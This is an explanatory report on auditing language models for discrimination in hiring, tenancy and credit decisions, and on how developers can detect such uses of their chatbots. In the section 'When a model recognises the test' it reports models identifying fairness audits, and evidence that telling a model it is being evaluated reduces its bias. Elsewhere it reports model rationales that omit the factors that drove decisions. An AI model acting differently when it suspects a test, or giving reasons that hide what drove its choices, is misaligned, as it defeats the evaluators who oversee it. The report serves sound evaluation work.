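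Some later tests found no such gap, or one in the other direction. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name to Google's Gemma 3 12B, which approved both groups at the same rate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that five models favoured women in loan decisions, and that Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favoured applicants from ethnic minorities.

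Tripathy and Buckmann also measured how the model's internal activity differed between Black and White names, then added that difference to its processing of other applications. This reversed nearly all of the decisions in one direction and few in the other. The model had therefore kept information about race that could affect its decisions, even though it had no effect in the ordinary test. The researchers also had another model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and it found wordings that produced a significant bias against Black names without openly asking for one. A loan officer is unlikely to write such a prompt by accident, but a model that gives a fair result with one prompt may still be biased with another.

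In a test of four small open models, the neighbourhood had a much larger effect than the name. For *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real 2023 applications that lenders had refused in five US states, all for homes in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The two versions in each of the 8,373 pairs had identical incomes, debts and loans. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications in Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one.

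Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Black names more than any other model in the test of 14 hiring models. A developer that tested only names in hiring could have concluded that the model favoured minorities, and one that tested only neighbourhoods in lending could have concluded the opposite.

The mortgage test probably overstates what would happen in a loan office. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a loan officer would have little reason to type in. It left out credit scores and savings, which were missing from the public data, so the models had less relevant information. Agarwal and colleagues also did not use the chat format the models were trained on, which may have changed how the models responded to instructions.

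Even so, the test revealed a problem that does not show up in approval rates. Mistral 7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of a New York application, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" in 51.3% of cases for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% for White ones. A finance-trained version of Llama cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender that copied these reasons into a refusal letter would give some applicants false reasons and others no reason they could act on.

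Bias can also enter before anyone assesses the loan, and a test that looks only at final decisions might never detect it. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on a preparatory task, searching bank statements for money from abroad. The models labelled 15.7% of transfers from people with English names as foreign, and the rate for non-English names was on average about 58 percentage points higher. A borrower called Ahmed could have to explain a deposit that nobody would ask Emily about.

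### Rental applications

Fewer of these studies have models assess tenants. One of the 70 questions Tamkin and colleagues used was about a private rental. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, 18 models rated a rental applicant from 0 to 100. Varying the applicant's gender, race, age, citizenship and education produced 32 versions, and each model rated every version ten times. On average, Black applicants scored 1.62 points higher than White applicants, women 0.72 points higher than men, and people with a degree 1.22 points higher than those without. White men without degrees averaged 86.62, 3.56 points below Black women with degrees.

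Differences this small could still decide which five of 40 similar applicants an agent invites.

All 5,760 rental ratings are based on one base application, with the same income, credit score and good references. They give a precise result for that applicant but little evidence about how the models would rate someone with a gap in their rental history. The prompt also stated race and gender outright. In credit and hiring, again with one base application for each, the same models gave slightly higher ratings to women and Black applicants. There were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which gave Black applicants lower credit ratings than White applicants.

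Landlords also read messages from applicants, and Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested whether dialect affects how models describe a tenant. They took 260 African American Vernacular English statements, each with a Standard American English equivalent, from an existing collection of Twitter posts, and added versions in Nigerian Pidgin and Standard Nigerian English. They measured how likely ten open models were to follow each version with positive or negative adjectives. In all ten, African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely than Standard American English did. In the tenant prompts, however, the models favoured Standard Nigerian English over Standard American English.

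The study measured word probabilities rather than decisions, and a language model produced the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them. It is a good reason to include dialect in a matched-application test, but it can't show that any applicant would be refused a flat.

### Whether the scores mean anything

A model that accepted people at random would show no average gap between groups. Testers therefore also need to know whether a model's decisions depend on the applicants' qualifications.

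One approach is to construct pairs of applications for which the right answer is known. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated résumés that met the requirements of real job descriptions. They then added or removed one, two or three relevant qualifications and asked models to choose the better candidate or decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 96% of the time on average. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, GPT-5 was right in 83% to 90% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 44% to 50%. In most of the mistakes, the model declined to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. On résumés that real people had posted online, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on average. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the method.

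*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used similar résumés in a November audit of whether four newer open models were ready for use in hiring. The researchers built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and ran each one 20 times per model, for 16,800 evaluations in all. They also tried six ways of asking for a judgement, from a yes or no to a ranking. Scores from 0 to 100 generally reflected changes in qualifications better than a yes or no. For one software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version every time. When asked to check each qualification separately, the models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of missing requirements.

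On this evidence, a small employer can't safely assume that every chatbot can tell when a required skill is missing. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés together, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second, so a test of rankings must rotate the order.

The audit found no significant overall effect from Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. It did find individual contrasts, such as a score of 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy" on the same weakened résumé. The researchers picked these contrasts out afterwards from many comparisons, so the contrasts are weak evidence of caste bias, but they do show that relying on a single score is risky.

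Roy and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that high-scoring applicants do better at the job. To test that, researchers need to know what happened to real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) uses records of about 10,000 real applications, which show whether each led to an on-site interview, an offer or a job. It compares nine general-purpose models with Match Score, a specialised hiring model made by Eightfold, where all four authors work.

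The main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Match Score reached 0.85, and the best general-purpose models reached 0.77. Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the general-purpose models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809.

The researchers' interest in the result and the study's design are both reasons for caution. Match Score was trained on past hiring data, which gave it an advantage in predicting whom employers would choose. If the employers saw its scores while they were choosing, the scores also influenced the outcomes they were being used to predict. The impact ratios don't come from matched applications. The researchers removed names and compared real groups of applicants, who may have had different experience or applied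 for different jobs. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774 for Native American applicants, had a margin of error of 0.071, so the true ratio could be above or below the four-fifths threshold.

The comparison does suggest that general-purpose models can predict employers' choices considerably better than chance, but it doesn't show whether those choices were good. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that records of past recruitment don't separate candidates' qualifications from which candidates the system showed to recruiters and which ones the recruiters preferred. A model could therefore copy recruiters' preferences perfectly without helping to find good staff.

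A model's predictions may be easier to test in credit than in hiring or tenancy, because lenders record whether borrowers repay. A tester could give a model old loan applications and compare its scores with the repayment records. The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the applicants lenders refused would have repaid.

### Whether the answer changes when nothing important does

The simplest check on reliability is to send the same request again. If 6% of a model's decisions change on a second run, a name test in which 6% of pairs get different answers may have measured only random variation. Gao and colleagues used the setting that makes answers most repeatable and ran each version once. Models can vary even at that setting, so Roy and colleagues ran every résumé 20 times.

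Testers can also swap one White name for another, as Tripathy and Buckmann did in a placebo test. If that changes as many decisions as swapping a White name for a Black one, the model is sensitive to names in general rather than to race.

Repeating a request also gives a more precise estimate for that application, but it doesn't enlarge the sample. Running each of 100 applications ten times still gives a sample of 100 applications.

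Wording and layout can change a decision too. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates and wrote five versions of each one's résumé with the same facts: the original, a padded version, one in paragraphs, one polished by AI, and one with the kind of errors that appear when software extracts text from a document. Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job. Changing the presentation altered the result of 29% to 46% of these comparisons. One in five comparisons was between equally qualified candidates, where a change does less harm, but that is too few to explain the whole effect. Even with the model best at picking the stronger candidate, the result changed in 29.6% of cases.

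### Whether the model favours its own writing

An applicant may write an application with the same chatbot that the recruiter uses to assess it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each model then compared its own versions with the originals and with other models' versions. Most models strongly preferred their own text to a person's, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés.

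The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so the percentages are out of date. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own writing over that of other models. Some of the effect may therefore be a general preference for AI-written prose, and an applicant could benefit from using any chatbot. Either way, someone who writes their own application is at a disadvantage that a test that varies only names or ages would not detect.

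### A minimum set of tests

A developer could run the following tests on any general-purpose model before release, without knowing of any recruiter, letting agent or loan officer who uses it. The proposed numbers are based on the sizes of the studies above and are for one setting, such as hiring. The developer would repeat the tests for tenancy and credit.

| What to test | What to run | Queries |
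|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 5,000 applications in five versions, each with a yes-or-no request | 25,000 |
| Scoring | 1,000 of those applications in the same five versions, scored from 0 to 100 | 5,000 |
| Ranking | 500 lists of five applicants, with two names for one of them and two orders | 2,000 |
| Summarising | 1,000 applications under two names, with another model checking each summary | 4,000 |
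| Setting criteria | 100 descriptions of a job, flat or loan, five times each | 500 |
| Repeatability | Nine more runs of the yes-or-no request for 500 applications | 4,500 |
| Recognising qualifications | 1,000 applications with one requirement removed, scored again | 1,000 |
| Preference for its own text | 1,000 applications that the model rewrites and then scores | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | **44,000** |

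For the US, four of the five versions could have names that suggest a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman, and the fifth could repeat one of these with an older applicant. Other countries would need other groups and names. In some applications, the developer should vary the neighbourhood or the writing style instead. For credit decisions, the developer should also ask the model for its reasons and compare them across the versions.

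With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error on a gap is about one percentage point, as long as no more than 13% of pairs get different answers. All but one of the 14 models in the hiring test met that condition on race. A test with 5,000 pairs would be enough to detect a gap like GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but could miss the smaller gaps in many later models. The developer would need four times as many pairs to halve the margin.

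Two of the tests need human judgement. Someone has to read the lists of criteria and look for requirements that exclude people for no good reason, such as the two years of continuous renting in the letting agent's list. Someone should also check a sample of the rewritten applications, because an invented skill makes the applicant look more qualified, and a higher score would then not show that the model prefers the rewritten style.

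Testing all three settings would take 132,000 queries. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that 1,000 queries, each with a full résumé and job description, cost $10 to $21 for the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models they tested. At those prices, all the queries would cost roughly $1,300 to $2,800, plus a little more because the ranking prompts contain five applications each. A newer model that reasons at length before answering could cost several times as much, although a developer running its own model wouldn't pay the retail price.

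## Why test results may not hold in everyday use

A developer's test shows how a model treats invented applications under the developer's own instructions. A recruiter may ask for a ranking where the developer asked for a score, paste in a page about the company's values, and then follow or ignore the answer. Any of these differences could make a clean test result a poor guide to what happens to real applicants.

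### Scores, decisions and rankings

A model may favour a group when it scores applicants one at a time but disadvantage the same group when it ranks applicants against each other. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found this kind of reversal in charitable aid. The 14 models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals individually, but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. If this also happened in hiring, a developer that tested only individual scores could report a slight advantage for applicants who were losing out in recruiters' shortlists.

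In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, from September 2026, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 invented profiles for each setting and gave each profile 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked applications in lists of four. Including some additional checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

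The researchers had planned 36 comparisons. For each type of question in each setting, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women with men. No difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, 56% of applications received a yes, and the rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Ratings were slightly higher for Black names, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction, so there may be a real but tiny advantage.

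A result like this is informative only if the study could have detected a difference. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the same analysis on them. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero, so it could not distinguish them from chance. Lukk's largest ranking penalty, for Asian claimants, was only 0.067 positions.

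For hiring, the researchers added 600 lists and could then rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 positions. They added none for lending, where the smallest ranking effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.132 positions, about twice Lukk's penalty. That is roughly equivalent to losing one place in every eighth list, and the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. The lending ratings were far more precise, so the study is good evidence against a large racial gap in those ratings, but it provides little evidence about lending rankings.

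Being first in the list raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions, or one place in about nine lists. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings, although the data can't establish that it was really larger. Rotating the order cancels the advantage in a test, but a letting agent will probably paste applications in the order they arrived. If people in one group tend to hear about flats later, the order could put them at a disadvantage that a test that only changes names would not detect.

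Vohra and Ravikiran's prompt also allowed ties, which is reasonable because any order between identical applications is arbitrary. But an agent who needs five names out of 40 wants a strict order, and the reversal might depend on forcing the model to give one. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original appeals through their own procedure, the results were in the same direction as Lukk's but too imprecise to confirm them.

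The study gives fairly strong evidence that these five models make similar hiring decisions for White and minority names, and for men and women, when the prompt is short and nothing else differs. It did not test age, dialect or rental applications. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. When they switched it on for two models, the lean towards Black names in hiring ratings shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

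In one of their checks, the researchers reworded the rating instruction for a subset of applications, and Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. A developer that tests a small sample of prompts could easily mistake the effect of weaker applications for an effect of names and publish the result.

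Employers also can't assume that different tests will rank models the same way for fairness. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audit tools on ten frontier models. The tools agreed that bias was present, but their rankings of the models matched no better than chance. Tools that forced the models to choose found a lean towards women, while tools that let them write freely found male stereotypes. If that pattern holds in recruitment, the same chatbot could favour women when it ranks applicants and men when it summarises their files.

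### When a model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran also examined whether the models could recognise a fairness test. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. Some requests contained four applications that were identical except for names suggesting four different races. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of these requests as fairness or bias tests. When they had to pick from five possible purposes, they picked the fairness test every time.

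The models also ranked all four applicants equally in each of these lists. This is only partly reassuring, because every list contained four copies of the same application, and recruiters compare different ones. A tester can't tell from these ties which of four different applicants a model would prefer, or whether their names would affect its choice.

The ties also don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. In other lists, all four names suggested the same race and gender, and the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied all of those too, and described 89% of them as fairness or bias tests. A tie is a sensible answer when four applications are nearly identical and the instructions allow it. Because nearly identical applications and recognition of the test always occurred together, the study can't separate their effects.

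The 100% figure is also weaker evidence than it appears, because offering "fairness test" as an answer seems to have prompted the models to choose it. They chose it for 74% of the placebo lists, where the applications differed in quality and every name came from the same group. When they described these lists in their own words, they called only 5% of them fairness tests.

A disguised test avoids the ties by using applications of different quality. Suppose a tester has a strong, a good, a fair and a weak rental application. In one list, the strong application has a Black name and the good one has a White name. In another, the names are swapped. Across many lists, names from each group appear on each application and in each position equally often. Any consistent difference in rank must then come from the names, although no single list looks like a test. The models' output described only 2%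 of the disguised lists as fairness tests and contained no ties. But differences in quality now determine most of the ranking, so the tester needs many lists to detect a small effect of names.

In Lukk's charity test, disparities were several times larger in disguised audits than in transparent ones, where the models mostly split the money equally. *Value Leakage* (2026) provides direct evidence that telling a model about a test changes its answers. Adding a note to a donation task, telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour, greatly reduced bias in almost all of them. That bias came from the models' own values, not from an applicant's race, and most models showed little sign of suspecting a test without the note.

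Developers should therefore keep obvious clues that a request is a test out of their prompts. The usual matched-application test already avoids many of these clues by sending each version in a separate conversation. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models requests containing a single application, no model described the request as a fairness test in its own words.

### Company details and selective hiring

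Everyday prompts often contain details that a test leaves out, and these can bring back a bias that the test did not find. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave models real IT résumés under different names and an instruction not to discriminate. With short prompts, the instruction kept racial and gender gaps close to zero, much as similar instructions had in Anthropic's 2023 study.

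The researchers then made the prompts more realistic. They added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They kept the instruction not to discriminate, but gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. With details about Meta, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11 for the open model Mistral Small and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

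The prompts that produced gaps would have been hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the language from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause. A letting agent choosing five of 40 applicants is nearly as selective as the top-10% rule, so a developer could reasonably include a similar limit in its tests.

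Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning on them never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who checks a chatbot's reasons for signs of prejudice could therefore miss bias in its shortlist.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model instead of the prompt. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about White people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length one, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, they replaced each activation *v* with:

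*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

The term *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The formula sets this value to the same neutral midpoint for every applicant and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers repeated this for gender.

The change reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case and less than 1 in most. It also worked when the résumé gave no name and suggested race only through a college, such as Morehouse or Emory. But it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than half a percentage point for two of the four models, 1.1 points for another and 3.7 for the fourth.

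This method requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers tried it only on open-weight models. A recruiter with a ChatGPT subscription couldn't use it, though OpenAI could. The method also neutralises only the characteristics chosen in advance, in this case two racial groups and two genders.

Vohra and Ravikiran's findings are compatible with these, because they used prompts with almost no detail about the employer. They also tested newer models. Neither study shows how a current model would respond to the kind of detailed prompt that caused problems in 2025.

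### Models that deliberate first

A chatbot may also reason or ask a question before it judges an applicant. For AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues had four models judge the same profiles in several ways. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step before answering, simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, or could request one more piece of information. Another condition added instructions of similar length that did not ask for reasoning. The models made 7,909 decisions across hiring, lending and triage.

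More elaborate procedures did not generally increase the differences between groups. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception at one step in lending, but its answers barely varied between runs, which makes the measure unstable.

The researchers analysed 34 combinations of model, setting and procedure, and found a consistent difference between groups in four of them after correction. All four were in hiring, two with direct answers and two with the simulated debate. White men scored lowest in each, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one of the four, Claude Sonnet accepted 50% of applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, although these rates come from only 24 profiles.

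Claude Haiku returned a request for more information on 8% to 17% of job applicants, depending on the group, and chance could easily explain that spread. A recruiter who had to ask one group for extra documents would burden that group even if the final decisions were equal, so developers should measure these requests too.

The test was better at detecting large effects than moderate ones. The researchers defined a large effect as 0.8 standard deviations of the model's variation between runs, and a moderate one as 0.5. In hiring, the test had a 98% chance of detecting a large effect and a 66% chance of detecting a moderate one. For Claude Haiku in lending, the chances were 92% and 48%.

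An earlier draft of the study reported a substantial disparity because of an arithmetical mistake. The researchers had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same request. Six random numbers tend to be more spread out than two. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the expected gap is 2.25 times as large even when the groups don't differ, and the draft reported a ratio of about 2.4. A fair comparison would use the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs of the same request.

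AgentFairBench also leaves out steps that many chatbots now take. Each judgement was a single request, and the benchmark did not supply the information that a model requested. A recruiter's chatbot might search the web for an applicant, and the search results could depend on the applicant's name. To test for that, a developer would have to let the model run the search and read the results.

### The person who reads the answer

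Employers often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to biased hiring advice from AI. They recruited 575 people in the US through an online platform and analysed 1,526 hiring choices by the 528 whose data were usable. For each choice, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate clearly lacked the qualifications. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they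 could control the bias.

With no advice or neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. For a high-status job, they picked more White than non-White candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI's bias was more moderate, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did.

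The 90% figure sounds more extreme than the effect on the candidates. The researchers excluded choices that included the unqualified person, so participants always picked three of the four qualified candidates. Even someone who followed the advice completely had to pick one man whom the AI had not recommended. When the advice was most biased in favour of White men, about 95% of the White candidates and 55% of the others got an interview on average, which is still a serious gap, with an impact ratio of about 0.58.

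Distrust of the AI gave participants only limited protection from its bias. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who rated the advice as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

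The experiment probably overstates the AI's influence on decisions where one candidate is clearly better, because its four main candidates were about equally good and following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and none had to work with the person they chose. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier findings conflict on whether people reduce an AI's bias or amplify it.

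The participants had an advantage over a recruiter who uses a chatbot, because they could read every résumé. A letting agent who asks a chatbot for the best five of 40 applications may never open the other 35. The recruiters who told interviewers they remained in control could be influenced in the same way without noticing.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't adequately address this influence. Its experiment supports that argument when candidates are similar and reviewers are hurried. A developer that finds a moderate bias in its model therefore shouldn't assume that users will correct the bias.

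### The same model at many employers

An applicant who is rejected for one job because of a model's mistake can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if the next employer's model makes the same mistake. Suppose ten employers each have a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting the applicant. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten do so is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the probability is one in five.

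Even a little overlap greatly raises the probability of rejection everywhere. If the ten employers share one verdict 5% of the time and otherwise decide independently, that probability is about 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, which is roughly 100,000 times what it would be if their errors were independent.

Switching to a different company's model may not help much, because models from different developers tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more among the more accurate models.

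The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés. They simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 employers used a varied mix of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models preferred the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6% among models trained only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns such a model into a usable assistant.

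The best evidence on real applicants concerns a specialised product rather than a chatbot. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations.

The table compares these results with the two extremes. The outer columns give estimates of how many people would be shut out at similar rejection rates if the decisions were independent or identical.

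| Study | Independent decisions | Observed | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: no interview from 20 simulated employers | 0.3% | about 20% | 75% |
| Bone and colleagues: at least nine of ten assistant models prefer the rival | about 1% | 17.3% | 50% |
| Bommasani and colleagues: no recommendation from ten applications | under 0.1% | 4% | about 42% |

All three results are far above what independent decisions would produce and well below what identical decisions would. But they include every rejection, even of people who were unsuitable for the job. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increased agreement between models to better recognition of qualifications, and only a small part to shared demographic bias.

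Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, which is another explanation for the pymetrics result and one that doesn't apply to chatbots. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that shared software makes a difference, although the two sets of applicants and jobs differed in many ways.

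Shared bias can also exclude some groups more than others. In the test by Bone and colleagues, the assistant models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The extra training had reduced older candidates' chances of selection by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and had reduced them in eight of the ten models. A developer that tested only for racial and gender differences could have missed this.

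None of these studies measures what happens when recruiters use the same chatbot without telling anyone. They write their own prompts for different jobs, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so their errors should overlap less than if they all used a single automated system. But many probably use the same product, since ChatGPT was by far the most common main tool in Resume Builder's 2025 survey of managers. The true rate of exclusion very likely lies between the two extremes, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

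An applicant whom every model ranks low may still find a job. If 30 employers all want the same few people, most will have to move down their lists, because each person can accept only one offer. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When employers all used the same model rather than a mix of models, successful applicants tended to get jobs they liked better, because the top-ranked applicants had more offers to choose from. But the applicants whom human raters had judged strongest were less likely to get a job.

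*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) sets out a moral objection for people who are at the bottom of every list. They could reasonably reject a system that shuts them out everywhere if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than just different ones.

The argument about moving down the list also works better for jobs and homes than for loans. A landlord with an empty flat will eventually try the next applicant, but a lender has no vacancy to fill and can just refuse. There is little evidence that lenders rely on general chatbots in this way, but if many did, a borrower whom the model underrated might not get a loan from anyone.

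## Whether developers can detect these uses after release

A developer that runs its own chatbot has evidence about undeclared use that surveys cannot provide. When a recruiter pastes in 300 CVs, for example, both the CVs and the request pass through the developer's systems. How much the developer can learn depends on how the recruiter accessed the model and whether the conversation shows what the request was for.

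### From the user's screen to the developer's records

Suppose a letting agent opens ChatGPT in a browser, uploads 40 applications and asks for the best five. The connection is encrypted, so the agency's network can normally log the website and the time but not the text. OpenAI holds the request, the files, the reply and the account details while it runs the model, and how long it keeps them depends on the type of account and its settings. It would have no record of whether the agent then phoned the five applicants or ignored the list, unless the agent mentioned it in a later message.

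Other routes give the developer less information about how the model is used. The table compares five of them. An API is a connection that lets another company's software send requests to the model.

| Route to the model | What reaches the developer | Coverage in published usage studies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Prompts, files, replies and account details | Good |
| Business account | Much the same, under a contract that may limit its use | Partial |
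| API with no data retention | The text while the model runs, but no lasting copy | Little or none |
| Another company's product | What the product sends, but often not who is using it | Partial |
| Downloaded model weights | Nothing | None |

Most of the published evidence comes from consumer accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, and the published results covered only individual users of Claude's Free and Pro plans. Anthropic stores consumer users' data for up to five years if they let it train models on that data, according to Plushcap (2025), a site that summarises company blogs. That policy does not apply to Claude for Work or the API.

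A recruiter who hides a free personal account from an employer is therefore using the type of account that developers study most. If the employer later approves the chatbot and buys a business account, the same prompts may disappear from the published statistics, so a fall in the consumer figures could simply reflect more employers buying business accounts.

Developers can analyse business accounts too. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* describes regular reports on how companies use its products. For these reports, OpenAI removed identifying details from messages and then classified their content. Anthropic has used Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. In principle, a developer could count relevant requests as the model processes them and keep only the total, if the contract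 allowed it.

When another company builds the product, the developer may receive clearer instructions but know less about the user. A tenant-screening product might begin every request by telling the model to assess a rental applicant. That use is easy to recognise, but it is also declared. If a letting agent compares applicants using a general email assistant, the product's instructions won't mention tenant screening. The developer may not receive the request at all if the product reaches the model through a cloud company. API figures in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) cover only traffic routed directly through Anthropic.

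Someone who downloads a model such as Llama 3.1 8B can run it on their own computer without sending the developer anything. The developer then has no conversations to analyze, so better analysis would not help it detect use of the model in hiring, tenancy or credit decisions.

### How a model can count conversations

Clio uses language models for most of the analysis, because a company's staff could not read millions of conversations and many users would object if they tried. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. For the letting agent, the answer might be "compare rental applications and choose five".

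Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to group the conversations. Another model uses a sample of answers from each group to write a description and a title, such as "Help with managing rental property". Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The analyst sees the descriptions and totals, but not the conversations.

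In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that price 10 million would cost roughly $4,900, which a large developer could easily afford. But sorting conversations by topic is easier than distinguishing a recruiter who is assessing a CV from the applicant who wrote it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged people asking for advice on their own CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information.

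Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude can answer in free text, which the tool groups, or choose from fixed options, which the tool tallies.

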